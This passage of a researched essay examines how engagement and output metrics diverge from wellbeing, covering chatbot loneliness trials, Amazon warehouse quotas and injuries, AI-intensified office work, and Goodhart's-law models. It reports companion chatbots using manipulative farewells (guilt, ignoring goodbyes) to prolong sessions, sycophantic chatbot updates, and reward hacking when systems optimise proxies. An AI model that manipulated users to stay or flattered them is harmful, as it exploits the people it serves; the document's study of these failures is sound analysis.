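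The link between chatbot use and wellbeing through time with other people is weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with wellbeing 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers recorded time with people only in the second survey. A person whose friends had moved away during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards.

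Drop-out could distort these results too. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to answer the second survey, and people who used chatbots intensively were less likely to. A simple comparison of the two surveys would therefore make users' wellbeing seem to decline even if nobody's had changed. The team corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully account for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

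People who used chatbots more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later, with each extra standard deviation of intensity nearly doubling the odds. Wanting companionship at the start made no clear difference to whether people stayed, so retention could not distinguish companionship use, which went with lower wellbeing, from other use. Zhang and colleagues argue that time spent and frequency of use can indicate a successful product without showing whether it displaces human company.

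### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

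People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, saw other people less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. The analysis adjusted for their scores on each measure at the start. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants largely chose how long to talk. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone going through a divorce that month may have talked to ChatGPT longer and also felt lonelier. The result about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

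The trial's comparison of voice and text has a related weakness. At equal daily use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less emotional dependence than text. But the voice also affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users, which loses part of the benefit of randomising. It would be safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they used the chatbot.

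Loneliness decreased slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot. They note that holidays or the season could have caused the decrease.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach as the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than companionship.

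| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of seeing people in person | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No significant effect |
| Broader psychological wellbeing | No significant effect |

Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. They don't seem to have worked less to make time for the extra company, because their working hours did not change significantly. In a survey two weeks after the break, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Taking a break successfully may itself make people feel competent, so this result doesn't prove that AI had been weakening their skills.

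This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes some people lonelier, because participants were randomly assigned to take the long break. The effect of the break is small, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Participants also rated their own loneliness, knowing which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the other group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who felt unable to manage without it would probably have refused.

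The trial also tested whether heavy users had more to gain from stopping. Loneliness fell no further among people who had spent more time with AI each day, but it fell further among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a company that identified at-risk users by their daily minutes would be using the wrong measure.

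### Therapy chatbots and relief from loneliness

Frequent use can also accompany benefits. A 2017 randomised trial tested Woebot, a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, on college students. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reports that most of the students used Woebot nearly every day for two weeks, and that their depression fell relative to that of students given only written information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical Woebot user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

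Later trials also found improvements in depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Heinz and others of a newer chatbot that generates its own replies instead of following a script. The researchers randomly assigned 210 people with conditions such as depression and anxiety either to use the chatbot for a month or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group.

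These trials rule out the idea that daily chatbot use is a bad sign in itself. They don't show that more use brings more benefit, because the researchers randomised who got the chatbot, not how long each person used it. Patients may also improve partly because someone has offered them help, which comparison with a waiting list can't control for. The researchers measured symptoms directly, so they didn't need to treat daily use as evidence of success. If a patient recovers and stops opening the app, the treatment has succeeded, even though the company has lost a user.

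Julian De Freitas and others found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that companion apps can ease loneliness. But much of the research on companions covers short periods, and the relief people feel after a conversation may not last.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial in which psychologists led by Ruo-Ning Li assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be as warm and attentive as possible.

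The students had hundreds of other new arrivals nearby who could become friends. A housebound person using a companion app at three in the morning may have no one else to talk to. To find out whether the app helps, a developer would have to compare using it with what that person would otherwise be doing, which session length doesn't measure.

### Goodbyes that prolong the conversation

Some companion apps increase session length by making it harder for users to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had an AI model pose as a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, with messages such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. More than a third of the replies were manipulative, and the researchers sorted these into six types, which included hinting that the user was about to miss something, implying that the chatbot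 would suffer if abandoned, and ignoring the goodbye.

Experiments with 3,300 American adults tested tactics chatbots use to keep people from leaving. People engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye when the chatbot used these tactics. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some wrote back only to object.

Suppose conversations on an app last 20 minutes on average. The company adds a hook to the chatbot's farewells, and half of its users stay for another four minutes. Average session length rises to 22 minutes, a gain of 10%. An A/B test would correctly find that the hook caused the increase, with no self-selection or reverse causation involved. The company's only mistake would be to assume that users wanted the extra time.

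As with flattery, a company can unintentionally produce a chatbot that pressures users to stay if it keeps whichever version has the longest sessions. Measuring use over months instead of minutes might discourage this, since participants who faced manipulative farewells also said they were more likely to abandon the app. But this depends on how easily users can leave. People who rely on a companion for support may resent being held back and still return the next evening.

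## Work output: warehouse quotas and AI-assisted office work

High output at work is probably weaker evidence of wellbeing than heavy use of an app, which at least reflects some choice by the user. Someone who resents an app's farewell messages can delete the app, but a warehouse worker who resents a productivity target usually has to find another job to escape it. Employers also control pay, discipline and the speed of the machines, so they can raise output in ways that an app developer can't.

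### How warehouse software measures pace

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes how Amazon tracks workers in its US warehouses, which employ more than 740,000 people. The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour policy, wrote the report for the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders.

| Measure | What the software records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
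| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Up to 450 items picked from storage, or 600 small packages sealed |
| Takt time | Average number of seconds between scans | 13 seconds for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off or inactive without an accepted reason, once the total reaches 30 minutes | More than an hour in a shift becomes "time off task" |

At 600 packages an hour, a worker seals one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Takt time, the average time per scan, includes pauses. A worker who averages 13 seconds makes about 277 scans an hour. After five minutes in the toilet, the same worker has to average 11.9 seconds for the rest of the hour to reach that total.

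Managers can see these figures during the shift. In some jobs, an automated system sends disciplinary write-ups to the slowest 5% of workers, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

Amazon says its expectations reflect what the team at each site achieves each week, adjusted for factors such as the season. This is fairer than a target invented at head office, because most people can meet it. But it can gradually raise the pace. If everyone hurries to stay out of the slowest 5%, the team achieves more and the expectation rises, but 5% of workers are still the slowest.

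### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

In 2020 an Amazon team began Project Soteria to find out why warehouse injuries had fallen sharply at the start of the pandemic. The team examined 42 possible factors, using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 workers. Injuries were more common where people processed more items per hour and lifted more weight. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

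The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep two pandemic policies, which had paused discipline for slowness and given workers more time off. The leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries that would not slow work or deliveries. When Amazon resumed writing up workers for slowness in October 2020, it wrote up the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5%, but it later went back to 5%.

Soteria's evidence has weaknesses. The pandemic changed many other things while discipline was on hold, and a member of another Amazon team later testified that Soteria might not have controlled for such factors. Reverse causation is also possible, since someone with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury. But the Senate HELP Committee found no sign that leaders raised these objections when they turned the proposals down. The reason given in the documents is the effect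 on productivity and delivery times.

After this refusal, the Soteria team began to calculate how fast people could work without pushing injuries above a set level, which made injuries a guardrail metric. By one calculation, pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without increasing injuries, provided Amazon also made seven other changes, including an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off. The committee found no evidence that Amazon did this. A guardrail set at the current injury rate can block changes that make work more dangerous, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make work safer.

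A 2021 pilot at a warehouse in Washington state suggests that safety and output can sometimes improve together. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job, and their musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and sprains, fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above its starting level by the end of the pilot. The pilot would have looked like a failure if judged only on output in the first weeks. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that the company made this programme permanent.

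### Why faster workers can have fewer injuries

In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot-carried container reached a worker. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the analysis, and it concluded that faster workers were injured less. People who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might be less skilled and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon then dropped the proposed trial of the pauses.

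Core AI's finding may well be correct, but it can't show how injury risk changes when the same person works faster, which was Soteria's question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced picker has a 4% chance of injury in a year at 250 items an hour and 5% at 300. A new picker has an 8% chance at 150 and 10% at 200. The experienced picker is faster and safer than the new one at either pace, but working faster raises the risk for both. Comparisons between dairy farms misled people about breeding for the same reason.

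Core AI also acknowledged that it had no data on the rates workers were expected to meet and couldn't follow individuals over time. Some of the slow workers in its data may therefore have been slow because they were already hurt. One Pennsylvania worker told the committee that he had picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and could now pick only 55.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, looked for the number of repetitions at which picking begins to endanger the lower back. It proposed a limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift, while pickers averaged 2,398. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Repetitions would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The team also estimated that every additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%.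 If that is a relative increase, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3% or 4%.

Amazon tested software meant to enforce the limit on repetitions with short breaks, and says the pilot showed that it didn't work. An Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The planned test was also too small to measure an effect on injuries. The result is a good reason to reject that software, but it provides little evidence about whether fewer repetitions would protect workers' backs.

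Amazon calls Soteria unsound and points to a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony from experts and employees and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal and deserves weight, although failing to prove a hazard doesn't prove that the work is safe. The committee relied partly on interviews with 135 workers, who may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, and Amazon gave it only 285 documents. The committee's best evidence is Amazon's own record of rejecting safety proposals because they might affect output.

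### What the injury figures show

Amazon's strongest reply is that its deliveries have become faster over five years while injuries have fallen. It attributes the speed to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps, not to pushing people harder. That is plausible, but it would also mean that delivery speed doesn't measure how fast anyone is working, much as eggs per cage didn't measure how well each hen was laying.

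US employers report injuries that need more than first aid, and regulators turn the count into a rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The recordable rate is measured per 200,000 hours worked, which is equivalent to 100 people working full time for a year. Amazon's safety update for 2025 reports that this rate fell in its US warehouses by 16% in a year and by 39% over six years. The rate of injuries that caused missed work fell by 79% over the six years but did not change in the last year. AllMind AI's *‘Get back to work’*, a news summary, gives an overall US rate of 5 injuries per 100 workers in 2025, compared with 7.6 in 2021.

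The improvement is substantial, but Amazon's warehouses started from a high injury rate. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that their rate in 2023 was more than 30% above the industry average and nearly twice that of other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because Amazon's own injuries raise the industry average. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by a coalition of unions called the Strategic Organizing Center, found that Amazon's rate in 2024 was still more than 80% above the goal it had set for 2025. The coalition's *'Get back to work'* reports that Amazon had 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 and 56% of the serious injuries. If hours were similar, Amazon's workers were about twice as likely to be seriously injured as other US warehouse workers.

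Amazon disputes such comparisons. It measures its large warehouses against others with more than 1,000 employees, and notes that its delivery operations had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

Lost-time injuries fell much further. Amazon's figures imply that an injury recorded in 2025 was about a third as likely to involve missed work as one recorded six years earlier (0.21 ÷ 0.61). Injuries may have become less severe, or Amazon may have moved more injured people to lighter jobs instead of sending them home. Workers on light duty don't count towards the lost-time rate, even if they are still in pain. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon's rate of injuries requiring a job transfer was 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 at other companies' warehouses.

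Even the recordable injury rate depends on who treats the injury. The committee accuses Amazon's first-aid centres of delaying referrals to doctors, which would keep some injuries off the record. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. Either way, an injury rate that managers have promised to reduce is subject to the same pressures as any other target.

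### Laws on quotas and automated management

California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in 2022, requires large employers to give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. Workers can also ask for their own speed data from the last 90 days. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. In June 2024 the state fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas and said it would appeal.

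By the end of 2024, four states had disclosure laws of this kind, and the Senate HELP Committee wanted a federal one. Workers at one New York warehouse who said that Amazon had ignored state safety laws have since won a state investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. These laws help workers challenge impossible targets, but they don't require employers to find out whether achievable targets are injuring people.

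EU law goes further on this point, but for different workers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It would not normally cover warehouse workers employed directly by Amazon. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Workers can also contest decisions affecting their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

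The directive's most relevant duties for wellbeing concern health. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, platforms must regularly evaluate how automated systems affect workers' health, safety and wellbeing. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, says platforms may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their physical or mental health. The directive also bans platforms from using them to process data about workers' emotional states, so a platform can't do the evaluation by having software guess workers' moods.

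Delivery and driving platforms need such checks. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts by counting missed work against their reliability, even if they had been ill or on strike. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings, and these completed trips look like good work in the data.

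Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that 23 of the 27 missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four that met it as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, but most platform workers will have to wait for these protections.

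### Office workers who take on more

Office workers who use AI assistants rarely have a timer on their screens, and many choose how much to do. *AI doesn't reduce work—it intensifies it* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) presents early findings from a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but did not require people to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

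Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers observed work on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and conducted about 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design and operations. Some employees wrote code by hand while an AI generated another version, or ran several AI agents at once. Others revived tasks they had long put off. Willison (2026), a programmer, recognises the pattern in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a note on the article, and calls the productivity boost "exhausting".

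Many employees found the extra work rewarding in itself, which makes this case harder to judge than a warehouse quota. On a desire theory of wellbeing, people who freely take on work they enjoy may be better off. But the researchers warn that the extra work can accumulate and lead to fatigue, burnout and poor decisions, and that the early surge in output can be followed by lower-quality work and staff turnover. If so, an employer who surveyed staff in the first month would see high output and enthusiasm but miss the later problems.

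Eight months of observation can reveal changes that a questionnaire would miss. But Ranganathan and Ye studied one company, with no comparison group working without AI, so they can't rule out that a busy year caused the changes they saw. They also don't measure how many people burned out.

A larger study, *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in working hours, using time diaries that Americans kept between 2004 and 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI began working longer hours and having less leisure, especially where competition was strong and workers had little bargaining power. The study compares occupations rather than randomly assigning AI to people, and most of its data predate today's assistants.

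### When AI raises both output and satisfaction

Other studies found that AI made people more productive and their work more pleasant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which allowed a comparison between agents with and without the tool. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained most. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. An earlier version of the paper found that fewer agents quit. These are real benefits in a job where much of the strain comes from angry customers.

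Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. People who used AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration. This is stronger causal evidence than the Berkeley study's, but the task lasted only a day, which is too short for fatigue to build up or for managers to raise their expectations.

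In a six-month experiment reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the experiment, workers who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers did not find that people took on different or additional tasks.

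*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely reported study, described scientists who discovered more materials with AI but enjoyed their work less. It should no longer count as evidence for either side, because in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

The remaining results may conflict less than they appear to. In the 66-firm experiment, individual employees were randomly chosen to get the assistant, so they could finish early while the rest of the office worked at the old pace. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, everyone had access to AI tools. If every employee can do more, colleagues and managers may come to expect more, and the extra work would fill the time saved. College students faced a similar collective problem with TikTok. No experiment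 has yet tested this explanation by randomly assigning AI to whole workplaces and tracking people's hours and health for a year or more.

### What people want the saved time for

People who want to be more productive don't necessarily want to produce more. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on interviews that an AI interviewer held with about 81,000 Claude users in December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. The most common hope was to do better work. But when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, many people talked about life outside work, such as having more time for their families. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother.

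Suppose two employees each save an hour with AI. One goes home, and the other completes another task. An output metric records a gain only for the second, although the first may have got what they wanted. The additional task may be the better outcome for people who hoped to do excellent work or earn more, but counting tasks can't distinguish them from people who wanted the time off. The interviews covered only people who already used Claude and agreed to talk, and recorded what they hoped for rather than how they spent the time.

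### Why happier workers producing more doesn't settle it

The best argument for using output as a sign of wellbeing is that happiness makes people more productive. Oswald, Proto and Sgroi tested this in *Happiness and Productivity* (2015) with experiments at a British university. They randomly chose some participants to watch a comedy clip or receive free snacks, then paid everyone for each correct answer in a timed adding task. Participants who were made happier were about 12% more productive. In a separate comparison, people with a recent bereavement or serious illness in the family did worse.

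Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, found a similar effect in ordinary jobs. Each week for six months, they asked sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres how happy they were, and linked the answers to sales records. To separate cause from correlation, they used local weather, which affects people's moods but is outside employees' control. Happier staff did not work longer, but they made more calls an hour and turned more of them into sales.

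These studies give employers a good reason to care about wellbeing. They don't show that a rise in output means people are happier, because happiness is only one of the things that raises output. Suppose a worker's output is

output = 100 + 12h + 20q

Suppose a worker produces 100 units, plus 12 if happy and 20 if facing dismissal for missing a quota. The 12 reflects Oswald and colleagues' result, and the 20 is invented. A happy worker who doesn't face dismissal produces 112 units, and an unhappy worker who does produces 120, so a manager who inferred happiness from output would mistake the unhappy worker for the happier one.

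Output would be a fair guide to happiness if nothing else changed. The experiments came close to this by changing people's moods while keeping the task and the pay the same. But a manager trying to raise output changes other things that affect it, such as targets, staffing, software and discipline. Economists' multitask model describes a related problem, in which rewarding the easily measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

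### When the people who are harmed leave

Output and survey scores can also stay high while work continually harms people who then leave. In a hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 workers, healthy workers rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10. Each year 300 of them develop chronic pain, fall to 4 and leave about four months later, and healthy recruits replace them. Around 100 workers are in pain on any given day, so the average stays at 7.6 from year to year. Over five years the job harms 1,500 people, more than the warehouse employs at any one time.

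Amazon's turnover has been high enough to make this possible. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that turnover among the company's hourly workers was about 150% a year before the pandemic. Some workers leave for something better, but others have little choice. The Senate HELP Committee says that Amazon dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because of failures in its time-tracking systems.

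Turnover could also help explain why Core AI found fewer injuries among fast workers. If people who can't tolerate the pace get hurt and quit, those who stay long enough to become fast will be unusually resilient. Their injury rate would then be low partly because the pace had driven others out, so it would be a poor guide to how the pace would affect a new recruit.

An injury rate still counts injuries to workers who have since left, whom a survey of current staff would miss. But it leaves out pain that people don't report or that becomes serious only after they leave. Burnout in offices seldom produces an injury record, so an employer that surveys only its remaining staff could wrongly conclude that AI suits everyone.

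The lower quit rate among the customer-support agents is therefore useful evidence in AI's favour, because it makes unhappy colleagues leaving a less likely explanation for their good results. But people also stay in jobs they dislike when they can't find others, so a fall in resignations is more convincing when similar workers without the assistant still leave at the old rate.

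## When optimising a metric lowers wellbeing

In most of the seven cases, the metric carried some information about wellbeing, which is why sensible people relied on it. Happier sales staff sell more, for example, and starving hens lay fewer eggs.

| Case | Metric | What it tracked | What it missed or masked | How people found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying hens | Eggs per hen | Hunger, disease, severe stress | Painful broken keels; frustration | X-rays, painkiller experiments, tests of what hens will work for |
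| Dairy cows and meat chickens | Milk yield; growth | Quality of care and feeding | Disease and lameness linked to breeding; hunger in parent birds | Genetic studies; gait scores; watching behaviour |
| Social media feeds | Clicks, replies, time spent | What holds attention | Anger; unwanted political posts; the cost of everyone else's use | Blind ratings of posts; paying people to leave |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Thumbs and return visits | What users liked at the time | Sycophancy | Testers' unease, then public complaints |
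| Flattering chatbots | Ratings of conversations | Feeling supported and understood | Less willingness to apologise; lower satisfaction with social life | Random assignment to different chatbots |
| Time with chatbots | Minutes and session length | Interest, habit and need | Slightly more loneliness; pressure not to leave | A randomised break from AI; staged goodbyes |
| Work output | Items per hour; tasks completed | Skill, effort and sometimes good mood | Injuries; longer working days | Amazon's injury studies; observation and interviews |

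Nobody found any of these gaps by studying the metric more closely. The evidence is uneven, since the farm cases draw on decades of records and most of the chatbot experiments lasted a few weeks or less. Developers can't use the table to predict whether raising another metric will do harm. Several formal models address that question, and the simplest has only two variables.

### Why a positive correlation is not enough

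Suppose a product has helpfulness h and compulsion k, where compulsion is a pull that brings people back whether or not they gain anything. Both are zero for the average product. People return for either reason, so the metric is M = h + k. Compulsion makes them lose sleep and time, so their wellbeing is W = h − 0.5k.

If h and k vary independently across existing products, each with a variance of 1, then M and W have a covariance of 0.5 and variances of 2 and 1.25:

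correlation = 0.5 ÷ √(2 × 1.25) ≈ 0.32

That is nearly as strong as the largest correlation Anthropic found between deliberate AI use and any of its wellbeing measures. An analyst could fairly report that users of high-scoring products tend to be better off.

Now a team takes an average product and raises M as far as its budget allows. The budget is

h²/a² + k²/b² ≤ 1

where a is the furthest the team could move helpfulness if it did nothing else, and b is the same for compulsion. M is highest when the team changes h and k in the proportions a² to b², which gives

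M = √(a² + b²)

W = (a² − 0.5b²) ÷ √(a² + b²)

Wellbeing therefore falls whenever b² is more than twice a², or when the team can move compulsion about 1.4 times as far as helpfulness.

| Furthest the team can move helpfulness (a) | Furthest it can move compulsion (b) | Change in metric | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +2.24 | +1.57 |
| 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 2 | +2.24 | −0.45 |

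The metric rises by 2.24 in both the best case and the worst. In the worst case, the same budget could have raised wellbeing by 1.41 if the team had aimed at wellbeing directly, half from more helpfulness and half from less compulsion. The metric would then have fallen by 0.71, so the release that was best for users would have failed an A/B test on that metric.

The correlation is misleading because it reflects how existing products differ, while the team can change its own product's compulsion and helpfulness in different proportions. If existing products had varied twice as much in compulsion as in helpfulness, as this team's product can, the correlation would have been −0.32, and the team would have had the right warning. Dairy farming had the same problem, because comparisons between farms mostly reflected differences in care, while breeders were changing the cows' genes.

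The threshold depends on the weight of 0.5, which is invented. If each unit of compulsion lowered wellbeing by only 0.1 units, wellbeing would fall only if the team could move compulsion more than three times as far as helpfulness.

Choosing among existing products is safer than building a new one to score well. If h and k follow normal distributions, a product that scores one point higher on M has wellbeing 0.25 higher on average. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a related result for a goal that varies more than the gap between it and the metric. As the required score increases, the correlation between metric and goal among the remaining candidates approaches zero, but the goal keeps rising, which they call the benign form of Goodhart's law.

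Selecting for the metric harms the goal in another of their examples, where the gap between metric and goal is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the gap, and the goal falls towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished over-optimisation that is useless for the goal from over-optimisation that harms it, and showed that the difference depends on how common such extreme gaps are. Bing's bug may be an everyday example. Few real improvements to a search engine would raise revenue per user by 30%, so a result that large was more likely to come from a fault.

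In simulations, researchers know the true goal, so they can see when a metric stops correlating with it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed correlated with shorter total commuting time. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, commuting time was longer than under ordinary driving. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

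Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour can guarantee some improvement in the true goal. The penalty has to be larger when the original correlation is weaker. Chatbot developers already use such a penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should reflect the situations a system gets into as well as the choices it makes there. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train a system to do well under the worst metric that would fit the same past correlation, and they report better worst-case results.

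### Measured and unmeasured tasks

In a workplace, the limited resource is mostly people's time and attention. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how strongly an employer should reward the measurable part of a job when the rest also matters.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. An hour spent on any of these takes the contractor the same effort. The contractor enjoys work up to a point, and will do that much for a fixed wage, dividing the hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no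 care is worth nothing, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though speed is valuable and measurable.

That last assumption makes the result extreme, since most careless jobs are worth something. Their more general model allows the tasks to compete only partly, or even to help each other. If the employer can measure one task without error and can't measure the other at all, then

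best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task increases the difficulty of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it.

Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks compete and the ratio in brackets is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If they help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 14. To decide how hard to push a metric, an employer therefore needs to know how the tasks affect each other as well as how accurately the metric measures the task. Drilling pupils for a test leaves a teacher less time to encourage curiosity, though curiosity may be easier to encourage in pupils who can read well.

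Lifting carefully slows down warehouse picking, so a strong incentive for speed risks making workers lift less carefully. Similarly, a cow has limited energy to divide between producing milk and resisting disease. The model fits AI training less exactly because it describes people choosing how to spend effort, but it still applies to the extent that a reply has limited room and praise takes the place of criticism.

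### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider what happens if an optimiser keeps optimising a metric. In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Because they compete for limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of their squares at 100.

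Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The table shows how such a system changes from an invented starting point, assuming that no quantity can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and community wellbeing (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
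| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

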